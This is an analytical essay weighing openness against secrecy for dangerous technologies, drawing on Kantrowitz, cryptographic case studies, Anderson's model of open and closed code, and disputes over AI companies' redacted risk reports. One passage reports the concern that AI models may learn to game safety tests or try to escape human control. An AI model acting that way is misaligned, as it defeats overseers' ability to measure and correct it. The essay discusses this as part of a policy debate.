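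Some work is also hard to divide. Thousands of people can each check part of a program or run a small piece of a simulation, but they may struggle to design one active shield whose parts all have to work together. Publishing a design so that people can repair it also lets attackers study it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson stated his conclusion about software in the title of a paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The security record of open-source code can show how far the real world departs from that ideal, and whether the difference favours attackers or defenders.

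Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses are a poor comparison because they rarely kill anyone. He replied that people are more willing to release them and less serious about stopping them for that very reason, so society would respond far more strongly to a lethal replicator. That is plausible when people can foresee the danger. But defences against computer viruses improved through years of attacks that did limited damage, and defenders could not learn the same way from a replicator that could destroy the biosphere.

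### Defences that arrive late

Cascio expected a worldwide "swarm" of volunteers to find answers far faster than an official bureaucracy "worried about being blamed". He may well be right, but the defenders also have to be faster than the attackers.

Suppose a small official team would need six years to develop a defence in secret, and attackers would need ten years to discover the weapon for themselves. Secrecy would have the defence ready in time. If publication brought in enough volunteers to finish the defence in three years, but also let attackers build the weapon in two, the world would be unprotected for a year. Openness would be better if the official team needed twelve years, because secrecy would then leave the world unprotected for two years instead of one.

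After a defence is found, somebody still has to produce it and persuade people to use it. Ordinary people can sometimes act on new information very quickly, as the passengers of Flight 93 did in September 2001 after hearing about the other hijackings by telephone, but most defences take longer. One way to measure whether defences spread in time is to track how quickly people install fixes for known software flaws.

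### Work driven underground

Cascio's examples of secretive organisations were the US National Security Agency, the cult Aum Shinrikyo and the agricultural company Monsanto. These examples show that powerful groups work in secret, but not that restrictions made them do so. An intelligence agency is secretive by design, a company hides its methods from competitors, and a cult planning mass murder would hide its plans even under more permissive laws.

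Biological weapons are a better case for the fifth premise. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that Joy admired, then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. Joy could fairly answer that the convention had no inspection system and that he was asking for one. But his plan still depends on inspectors finding small laboratories around the world, which is much harder than finding a uranium plant.

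A government can also ban the public from doing research while continuing it itself. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, treated this as a possible future for nanotechnology, distinct from outright prohibition and modest regulation of civilian research. The Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes Kurzweil's warning that "dark government programs" and underground development would create an unstable world in which the dangerous uses would probably come to dominate.

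Openness does not eliminate secret programmes. Cascio himself thought that no country would risk falling behind its rivals, whatever treaties it had signed. A country that thinks this way has as much reason to hide its best work as to ignore a ban. It can also read everything that open laboratories publish and share nothing in return. Openness does give outsiders enough knowledge to recognise signs of a secret programme and judge what it might be able to do. This benefit is hard to measure, as is the number of secret programmes that restrictions have created, because historians can study only the ones that somebody discovered.

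## How secrecy breeds error and corruption: Kantrowitz's argument

Cascio worried about what secretive groups might do with a dangerous technology. Fifteen years earlier, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had argued that secrecy also makes people worse at developing such technology. If he was right, a democracy that hides its research to stay ahead of a rival will tend to lose its lead in the long run.

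Kantrowitz (1989) made this case in *The Weapon of Openness*, a short essay for the Foresight Institute. He had done military research himself. According to *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a 1989 profile in *Reason* magazine, his experiments in the 1950s helped work out how to keep missile warheads from burning up in the atmosphere. He was also an early supporter of Drexler's ideas. Peterson wrote in *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor* that the essay still guided the institute's work.

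Kantrowitz wrote that AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, including Drexler's self-copying assemblers, might have military uses as important as nuclear weapons. He thought satellites and arms control treaties had made the superpowers open enough with each other to live with nuclear weapons, but that living with the new technologies would take much more openness.

### Bohr's open world

The essay's title comes from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who said that secrecy was the best weapon of a dictatorship but that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". Near the end of the Second World War, Bohr met President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill and urged them not to treat the atomic bomb as a secret. According to Reason, he wanted governments to discuss the bomb openly at international meetings, so that the Soviet Union and other powers would join treaties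 before an arms race began. Kantrowitz called the effort "a complete failure". Bohr made another appeal for an open world in a 1950 letter to the United Nations, but that also failed.

Openness between states may not bring peace, even if every government agrees to it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Aftergood (2006) described the political scientist Kristin Lord's argument that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, which more information will not resolve. A strong state that learns how weak its neighbour is may decide to attack. Aftergood considered this danger rather hypothetical, because governments still hid so much. It seems more serious in the kind of nanotechnology race Gubrud described, where a country that could see that its rival was an hour ahead might feel it had to strike at once.

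Kantrowitz asked for less than Bohr, proposing that the United States open part of its research whatever the Soviet Union did. By openness he meant public access to the information people need to make public decisions, and he accepted that adversaries would read it too. His "weapon of openness" is the strength a society gains from being more open, minus what its adversaries gain. His argument concerned the development of military technology during a long peacetime rivalry. He did not object to hiding the positions of submarines, and he thought secrecy and surprise were essential in war.

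He first supported it with history, arguing that open societies had thrived in competition with closed ones and that technology had advanced fastest in the most open places, Western Europe and America during the industrial revolution. This is weak evidence, because those countries had many other advantages and were not always open about their technology. Britain, for example, restricted the export of textile machinery until 1843. Kantrowitz's account of what goes wrong inside a secret project is more persuasive.

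### Trial and error in a secret project

Kantrowitz took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that science progresses by trial and the elimination of error. Secrecy slows down both.

Trial means giving unexpected ideas a chance. People at the top of a hierarchy rarely welcome a really new idea from below, so an inventor usually has to win support outside the organisation first. In a secret project, insiders may not seek that support, and outsiders do not know what the project needs.

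Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which protect somebody's prestige, political position or money. Suppose a general has promised Congress that a new sensor will work, and an engineer finds that it won't. If the physics is public, scientists with nothing to fear from the general can check the engineer's calculation and publish the result. If the project is secret, the engineer can complain only to people with clearance, many of whom may depend on the general for their budgets. The dispute will still sound scientific, but the side with more political power will probably win.

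Money makes this worse, because the leaders of a large government project constantly need allies, and a technical choice can decide whether funds go to Ohio or Texas. Outside critics force them to consider the technical merits as well.

Secrecy does more damage to more ambitious projects. A small improvement to an existing machine needs little new knowledge, so careful planning may be enough. A large advance requires research and invention, and the people working on it will make many mistakes that nobody could plan for. AI and nanotechnology require large advances, so Kantrowitz's argument, if it is right, should apply strongly to them.

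### How abuse spreads

Secrecy also helps people hide misconduct. In 1982 President Reagan issued an order that forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz pointed out that this amounted to ordering criminals not to conceal their crimes. He read these prohibited purposes as a summary of what officials can gain from secrecy.

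Kantrowitz argues that abuse of secrecy spreads by example. When an official classifies a report to hide a failure or beat a rival agency and goes unpunished, colleagues notice that it worked, and some do the same. As more people join in, the rules become harder to enforce, which makes abuse safer and speeds its spread.

This takes time, so secrecy can work well in an emergency. Many of the scientists who joined new American research organisations at the start of the Second World War brought the habits of open science with them, and their colleagues might not have tolerated anyone who used secrecy to get ahead. Kantrowitz was convinced the results would have been very different if the country had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system. He thought short-term successes like these partly explained why people believed in secrecy.

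If this is correct, Drexler's plan for the first assemblers has a time limit that he did not discuss. The leading force, which would control the only unlimited assemblers, might stay honest and competent if it needed only a few years to build its active shields. If the shields took several decades, it would have plenty of time to become corrupt or incompetent, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Drexler wanted its institutions to be as open as their mission allowed, which would help, but outsiders still could not inspect the most dangerous work.

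### Open research beside secret research

Kantrowitz wanted the government to fund cheap, unclassified academic research on the same subjects as its secret projects, without abolishing those projects. He called this research "uncoupled open programs". The researchers would have no connection to the classified work, so an adversary could not learn anything about it from the topics they chose. Their research would not reveal what the government had secretly decided, but it would give the public enough knowledge to debate those decisions sensibly.

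His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. An attacker could release many decoys along with the real warheads, and if the defenders could not tell them apart, the system would fail. The government classified this subject, so the public debate consisted of experts offering conflicting interpretations of secret information.

Kantrowitz proposed keeping the design of any particular decoy secret, because anyone who knows it can more easily pick out the real warhead, but making public the basic science of making and recognising decoys. If researchers working in the open kept finding decoys that no defence could recognise, critics would have a conclusive case against the system before the country spent a fortune on it. If the defence could deal with everything the researchers suggested, its supporters would have a much stronger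 case.

Kantrowitz had some reason to think that public argument could settle technical questions. Since the 1970s he had promoted a "Science Court", in which scientists on opposite sides of a controversy would cross-examine each other in public about the facts. In a 1985 trial of the idea at Dartmouth College, four scientists, including a prominent critic of the missile-defence programme, found that they agreed about much of the technology. Drexler adapted the Science Court in *Engines of Creation* under the name "fact forums".

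The Soviet Union could have read the open research and used any good ideas for decoys. Kantrowitz accepted this drawback because he expected the United States to gain more from better decisions and less division at home. His approach works only if researchers can separate the general science from the dangerous design. That is fairly easy for a decoy, because its exact shape and materials matter a great deal. It could be much harder for a replicator or an AI model. A rival still needs engineers and factories to turn published physics into a missile, but anyone with enough computing power can run a downloaded model immediately.

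### The dispute over academic cryptography

Kantrowitz's other example was cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), objected to academic research on the subject. He feared that mathematicians would show other countries that their codes were insecure, or invent codes that the NSA could not break. During his time at the agency, the government introduced controls on the publication of such research.

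Kantrowitz thought Inman had unintentionally made the case for openness. The NSA was worried about a handful of mathematicians around the world who had no access to its secrets, so it evidently believed they might discover things other countries' secret agencies would miss. Kantrowitz asked why the NSA wouldn't miss them too. Open research would warn Americans about weaknesses in their own codes before an adversary used them. According to *Reason*, he noted that in both world wars the Germans kept trusting codes the British had already broken.

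This clever reply does not fully answer Inman. The NSA could believe, without contradiction, that it was better than every foreign agency and so had less to learn from academics. It had some grounds for this, since it probably knew of one important attack on ciphers years before academics published it. Inman's second fear also concerned a real loss, because the United States loses intelligence if foreign governments read the open literature and adopt codes that nobody can break. Kantrowitz wrote that he saw "no tension between the national interest and openness" in this case, although his own definition requires him to subtract what adversaries gain.

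The German example supports the case for secrecy as well as the case for openness. Secrecy probably contributed to German officials' overconfidence in their codes, but the British could exploit that mistake only because they kept their codebreaking secret. The example also comes from wartime, when Kantrowitz expected secrecy to work.

### Little evidence of steady decay

Kantrowitz gave few concrete examples and cited little research. He admitted that scientists, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness because publication earns them rewards, just as access to deeper secrets brings officials status. He told Reason that he would "like to know the history of secrecy better" and expected it to contain many cases like the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran. A researcher who looks for such cases will find them, but testing the theory would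 require comparing them with secret projects that went well and open projects that went badly.

Most private companies develop products in secret, and many innovate very successfully, which is a difficulty for Kantrowitz's argument. He hinted at a reply when he expressed doubt about operations that escape both public scrutiny and the "free marketplace". A company can hide a bad design from its competitors, but customers will eventually discover that the product does not work. This reply seems right, but it changes the argument, since secrecy would then be harmful mainly where nothing else exposes mistakes. Customers can tell an AI company that its model writes poor code, but they are much less likely to discover that the company has misjudged a catastrophic risk, and they never use the models it keeps for itself.

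The claim that secret organisations get steadily worse is the most doubtful part of Kantrowitz's theory. The NSA, large defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA have all done secret work for decades, and they did not obviously become less capable between the 1950s and the 1980s. This evidence is not conclusive, because growing budgets may have hidden a decline, the same people might have achieved more in the open, and secret organisations can hide their failures better than most. But Kantrowitz made the claim, so he needed to provide the evidence. The Manhattan Project cannot settle the question, because it was a new wartime organisation of the kind he considered an exception.

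Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the harm it does grows. Suppose that secrecy brings a country 10 units of benefit a year, while error and abuse do 2 units of harm in the first year and one unit more in each later year. Secrecy is worthwhile for eight years, breaks even in the ninth and does net harm after that. By the end of the seventeenth year, the country has lost everything it gained. If the harm stays at 2 units a year, secrecy can remain worthwhile for as long as the rivalry lasts. Kantrowitz's account of how secrecy protects errors could be correct whether or not the harm grows, and only his account of how abuse spreads gives a reason to expect it to grow.

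Research on companies offers a little support for openness, though not for the idea that secrecy leads to decay. In *Openness vs. secrecy in nanotechnology*, McMillan (2010) found that companies' scientific publications were a very significant predictor of how much they patented. He suggested that companies would probably be wise to publish more, somewhat as universities do.

This is very weak evidence about security. A company with many good scientists may produce more papers and patents without either causing the other. Patents are also a poor measure of what a secretive company achieves, because patenting an invention requires disclosing it, so a company that keeps its best work as trade secrets could look unproductive. Most importantly, McMillan measured research output, and a country deciding whether to publish a weapon-related discovery also needs to know what its adversaries would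 do with it.

### Secrecy about AI risks

AI companies now publish reports about the dangers of their models but keep much of the evidence private. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has seen some of what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leaves out. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

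In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because models that help build their successors could leave people less time to find and correct mistakes. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

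*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

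This case shows how secrecy could let a cherished error persist. If METR and Anthropic had both misread the redacted evidence, almost nobody else could have found out. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The case is not a clear example of such an error, though, because Anthropic's staff acknowledged the uncertainty privately, so secrecy left the public less well informed than the company.

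Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The commercial reason is weak if the public's safety is at stake, but the second reveals a gap in Kantrowitz's argument. Kantrowitz counted faster progress as a benefit of openness because he had in mind a contest between two countries. If a technology could harm everyone, including the country that builds it, helping all developers move faster may make things worse. Finding errors is still valuable, so the best information to publish would help people find mistakes about risk without showing them how to build a stronger model.

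Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing such evidence. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a company's safety tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game them. Outside auditors therefore have no accepted standard to check a company against, and Cotra doubts that scientists can develop one if they must rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see.

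Kantrowitz's division between the science and the design would suit this problem in principle. Companies could publish how they measure risk and what they find, and keep their training methods secret. In practice, the science and the design overlap more here than they do for decoys. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Uncoupled research is also more limited here than in cryptography, because an academic cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer allows it, while a mathematician can study ciphers without the NSA's help.

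The US government has been secretive about its own AI tests. In August 2026 the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see the framework because the administration had not disclosed its contents, which companies took part or what law authorised it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

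Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. Another 28 records were mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. Officials cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the framework and the emails. They withheld a draft executive order, the only record they identified as covering the legal authority, solely under the exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

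Kantrowitz would probably have accepted some of this secrecy. A list of partners with early access could tell spies whom to target, and details of a test might help a developer cheat on it. But he used "openness" to mean access to the information citizens need to make public decisions, which includes the general rules for releasing AI models and the law behind them. The framework was only about three months old when the government refused to release it, so the case cannot show whether secrecy corrupts an institution over time. The secrecy does prevent independent scientists from checking whether the review is any good. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were valid.

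## Secret keys and secret designs: encryption and source code

Cryptography is a good test of Kantrowitz's faith in openness. People have protected messages with both secret and public methods for more than a century, and in many cases it is clear how well the methods worked.

The owner of an encryption system might hide both the scrambling method, called the cipher, and the key, which is a number. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should not need to hide the cipher. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists his six rules, including that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble and that users should be able to change their keys easily. Kerckhoffs's principle now means that a system's security should depend only on its keys.

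His reason was practical, since thousands of soldiers may use the same method. A page on cryptography from Rutgers University lists ways the enemy can learn it, including from captured instructions, stolen equipment and employees who change sides.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the principle into an assumption that the enemy "knows the system being used". In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". He also answered the objection that codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. If they must consider several possible ciphers, the choice of cipher is part of the key.

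His answer lets us estimate how little security a secret design may add. Suppose the enemy knows that a cipher is one of 1,000 equally likely designs, and has to try every key for each. Hiding the design multiplies the work by 1,000, about as much as adding ten binary digits, or bits, to the key. Lengthening a key is usually much easier than designing a new cipher. An entirely original cipher might not be on the enemy's list, but Shannon thought its owner should still expect the enemy to learn about it eventually.

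A key is a better secret than a design for other reasons. It is small, so few people or machines need to hold it. Users can replace it in moments, while a new design may take years. Each user can have a different key, so someone who steals one can read only that user's messages.

A cipher can have many possible keys and still be unsafe. One that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 400 trillion trillion keys, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of scrambled English are usually enough to determine the message. The method itself must also be strong, and the best way to test that is to let capable people try to break it.

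### Secret ciphers that failed

The MIFARE Classic chip was used in London's Oyster travel card, in hundreds of other transport systems and in passes for offices and government buildings. NXP, the manufacturer, kept its cipher secret. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands announced that they had worked out the cipher and could recover its keys. The university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) says that recovering a key took less than a second with a tiny amount of data from a genuine card reader. A building that used the same key for every card and reader had also lost one of the main advantages of keys.

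NXP asked a court to stop the researchers from publishing, and lost. In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run* (2008), the American security expert Bruce Schneier called the chip's design "kindergarten cryptography" and argued that secrecy had kept customers from finding out how bad it was. Secrecy had not stopped others from learning the design, since a Chinese company was already selling a compatible chip. Publication still had a downside, because nobody can fix millions of plastic cards with a software update. Schneier worried less about free rides on the Underground than about the buildings that relied on the chip to control entry.

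TETRA is a radio standard used by police forces, armies, railways and pipeline operators around the world, and its ciphers stayed secret for much longer. The European standards institute ETSI developed the standard in the 1990s and showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted the ciphers from a radio and reported five serious vulnerabilities, two of them critical, in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023).

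The worst problem with the ciphers was deliberate. One of them, TEA1, officially had an 80-bit key but secretly reduced it to 32 bits. This cut the number of possible keys by a factor of about 280 trillion, and an ordinary laptop could try all that remained in under a minute. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* (2023) that export controls had made the reduction necessary. Manufacturers knew about it but the public did not, so a railway company could easily believe it had bought much stronger protection. This is close to what Kantrowitz feared, because secrecy hid the weakness from the people who had most reason to object.

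Murgatroyd also made the good point in ETSI's defence that, apart from the weakness in TEA1, the flaws were in TETRA's communication protocol, which had been public all along. Publishing a design lets experts examine it but does not ensure that they will. The secret ciphers may have discouraged experts from examining the rest of TETRA, though that is hard to prove.

At the time of the interview, ETSI was also keeping its replacement ciphers secret, on the strong recommendation of governments. But that November, ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish both the old and the new ciphers so that researchers could find flaws before equipment came into wide use. Murgatroyd had said that users who needed high security should add a second layer of encryption. Two years later, the same researchers found vulnerabilities in that second layer too, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers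 more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025).

These cases do not prove that every secret cipher is weak, because a good one may remain secret while outsiders hear about the ones that fail. A government can also design a cipher that would stay secure if exposed and still keep it secret. But that requires the government to have its own expert reviewers, and a company such as NXP may not have such experts or may not listen to them.

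### Testing ciphers in public

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public contest for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. Researchers submitted designs, and anyone could attack them.

One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round. The Hacker News (2022) reported in August that Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken it in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers then advised people not to use it, according to NIST's *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025).

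The contest worked, since SIKE never became a standard. But researchers had submitted SIKE by November 2017, so it had been under public review for more than four years before it was broken. NIST does not treat long review as proof of safety. It wants standards based on different mathematical problems so that one discovery cannot break them all, and in 2025 it chose a fourth-round candidate called HQC partly for this reason.

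AI now takes part in the testing. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK, another NIST candidate. An attack using it recovered a key for a test version of HAWK in under four hours on a 96-core server. No system in use was affected.

### What IBM and the NSA knew about DES

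With the Data Encryption Standard (DES), experts kept an important secret for many years, and the cipher they published was still good. IBM designed it around 1974 with advice from the NSA, and it became a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM's team had discovered differential cryptanalysis. This technique attacks ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages with chosen differences and comparing the results. The team strengthened DES against it but, after talks with the NSA, kept it secret, because it worked against many other ciphers and disclosing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990. Their attack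 on DES was impractical because it needed roughly 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's own machine.

DES had a different weakness that anyone could see. The NSA had cut its key to 56 bits, which critics said from the start was too short. Schneier recalls in *The Legacy of DES* (2004) that in 1998 a $220,000 machine found a DES key in a few days by trying the possibilities. By then, users who wanted more security had been able to switch to a version with a longer key for years, whereas TETRA's customers had no public warning about TEA1.

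DES is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because it could resist attackers who knew both the cipher and the technique of differential cryptanalysis. IBM and the NSA published the cipher but kept the technique secret, and for about 16 years this worked well for the United States. But the secrecy harmed others. The Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, apparently without knowing about differential cryptanalysis, and academics later used the technique against it.

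Publishing DES also helped to expose the secret attack it was designed to resist. Schneier credits DES with creating cryptography as an academic discipline, since many of the field's first researchers began by trying to break the cipher or understand the NSA's changes.

A similar case began in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had helped each of them find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the companies told the US government but would not name the affected ciphers or publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and NIST's new post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

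Like IBM, they are hiding the attack and pointing people to a public defence. But IBM strengthened DES before anyone relied on it, while these ciphers are already in use. The secret may also be harder to keep, because two companies found the weaknesses separately and a third could do the same.

Only days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three supported the standards' security and one described a new quantum attack, which would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Publishing that attack is easy to justify because nobody can carry it out.

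### Anderson's argument about source code

A program is much larger than a cipher and usually contains many flaws. Open source code helps both defenders and attackers find them. In 2002 Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, the two effects cancel out.

He started from research on software reliability. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so each further flaw takes longer to find. After a long period of testing, the chance that the next test will reveal a flaw is roughly

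E ≈ K/t

where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the quality of the original code. An attacker is, in effect, another tester.

Now suppose that the owner hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The attacker's chance of success falls by a factor of λ. But the defenders have also been working under this handicap, so their t tests have achieved only as much as t/λ tests of open code. Together, the two effects give

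E ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as before.

For example, suppose that after 10,000 hours of testing an open program, an attacker would need another 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If the code had been closed and flaws were five times harder to find, the defenders' 10,000 hours would have achieved only as much as 2,000 hours of testing open code. An attacker who could read the code would then need 2,000 hours to find a flaw. But closed code also slows the attacker by a factor of five, so the attacker still needs 10,000 hours.

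Anderson argued that a company could not escape this result for long by letting only its own staff read the code, because outsiders would soon do most of the testing. If 50 employees test a program for six months and reading the code makes them 100 times as effective as outsiders, their work equals 30,000 months of outside testing. A group of 20,000 outsiders would do that much in six weeks.

### What upsets the balance

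Anderson's result holds only if software has many independent flaws, people find them at random, and owners repair them immediately. He never claimed that real software meets these conditions, and he thought the departures from them were what mattered.

Software owners often delay repairing flaws. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. His own team gave one company nine months to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent those months arguing about which department was to blame. When to publish flaws is a separate problem, but a closed program gives its owner more opportunity to ignore them.

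Flaws may not be independent either. Banks used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity may have protected the banks until then, but it also left many related flaws undiscovered.

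Attackers can choose where to look, and a hostile government might pay a team to check an obscure part of an operating system. Few volunteers will do the same, because they like to work on problems that annoy them. On the other hand, programmers may write more carefully when they know that strangers will read their code.

A large supply of rare flaws favours attackers whether the code is open or closed. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and can find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the attacker's is about 0.1%.

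Direct comparisons of open and closed code are less informative than this theory. In the early 2000s, people reported about 50 vulnerabilities a year in closed-source Windows and about as many in open-source GNU/Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it, so Anderson's formula implied that it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He suggested that better code or more effective testing had helped GNU/Linux make up for having fewer users.

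That is possible, but reported flaws are a poor measure of the flaws that exist, and the two systems differed in many other ways. Anderson wanted someone to study a program that had split into an open version and a closed one. That would be a much fairer test, because both versions would have started from the same code.

### AI as a reader of code

Open code can contain serious flaws for a long time before anyone reports them. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was there for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. In 2026 AI systems found much older flaws in open code that people had reviewed heavily. Making code public does not ensure that enough people read it carefully. AI can now do some of this reading, and its discoveries make open code safer if maintainers see them before attackers do. This is one reason some AI developers restrict access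 to their best bug-finding models.

Companies usually distribute closed programs in compiled form, as machine instructions that are hard for people to understand. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI increasingly helps people work out what these instructions do, so hiding the source code gives less protection than it used to. The technical point is sound, although Hugging Face hosts open AI models and so has an interest in this conclusion.

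Anderson's formula suggests how serious the change could be. In the earlier example, the defenders had tested a closed program while flaws were five times harder to find. If AI lets an attacker read the compiled program as easily as source code, the attacker needs 2,000 hours to find a flaw instead of 10,000, even though the program hasn't changed.

The owner of closed software can respond by using AI to search the source code for flaws. This might give closed software an advantage, because a company can now run thousands of AI testers on code that attackers see only in compiled form. Anderson's assumption that outsiders would do most of the testing may then no longer hold. But the company has to pay for the search and fix the flaws it finds. Hugging Face points out that most old software built into devices is closed and no longer maintained. Attackers can examine this software with AI, and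 often nobody is left to fix it.

### Dangerous designs have no key

Bruns wrote in 2000 that peer review had made software and encryption safer and that "these advantages may also apply to nanotechnology" (quoted on the blog opendotdotdot).

The arguments for publishing ciphers may apply to some AI and nanotechnology. A public cipher is safe because its users still have a key that attackers lack. Shannon noted that a cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, since the codebreaker knows as much as the intended reader. But a complete design for a dangerous replicator is like that one-key cipher, because anyone with the design and the means to build it can use it, and there is no key to change after a leak.

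Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a better argument for publishing safeguards than for publishing weapons. The design of Drexler's sealed assembler laboratory is a good candidate for publication, because the sensors and demolition charge ought to work even against somebody who has the plans. If they don't, it is better to find out before millions of people own such a laboratory. This reasoning does not apply to a replicator that somebody designs inside the laboratory.

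Sometimes a safeguard is part of the dangerous machine. For example, the Foresight guidelines recommend replicators that obey only encrypted broadcast instructions. Engineers could publish the encryption method and keep the keys secret, as Kerckhoffs advised. But if they published the replicator's full design, a skilled attacker might build one without the encryption system. They would have to publish the encryption system separately, and reviewers might not learn enough about how it works inside the replicator.

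Other safeguards need a secret that changes, such as the times when guards patrol a building. A secret schedule is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the guards can replace it as easily as an encryption key.

### Encrypting a model's weights

Encryption can protect a model's weights from thieves while a company stores them or moves them between data centres. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls that computer may be able to copy them. Some chips keep the decrypted weights in a protected area, which makes theft harder.

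Encrypting the model's weights does not change what the model can do. If it can help with a biological weapon, a customer may be able to get that help without ever seeing the weights. The company's own staff can also misuse the model. And if the company releases the weights openly, it has to give everyone a readable copy, so encryption cannot keep the model from anyone.

A thief can also keep an encrypted file and wait for someone to break the cipher. Martin notes that officials already worry about this with other data, because some of it could still do damage if an enemy decrypted it ten years later. Stolen AI weights may be nearly worthless by then if anyone can train a better model. But a working replicator design could be just as dangerous as on the day it was stolen, so its owner would need a cipher that lasts much longer. The owner could later switch to a stronger cipher, but the thief's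 copy would still be encrypted with the old one.

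## Do defences fail once attackers expect them?

The hijackers' greatest advantage on 11 September 2001 was that passengers and crews did not know their plan. In earlier hijackings, airlines had tended to give hijackers what they wanted, and passengers had usually waited for the plane to land. The hijackers could count on passengers and crews to expect the same again, and the plan worked on three planes.

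The hijackers' plan failed on the fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93. Deseret News' *9/11 report details the struggle on Flight 93* says the hijackers attacked at 9:28 and herded the passengers to the back of the plane four minutes later. Ten passengers and at least two crew members made phone calls and learned that two other planes had hit the World Trade Center. Four passengers said that they and others were going to fight. The Independent reports that they never got into the cockpit but forced the hijackers to abandon their attack on the White House or the Capitol. The plane crashed at 10:03, killing everyone on board.

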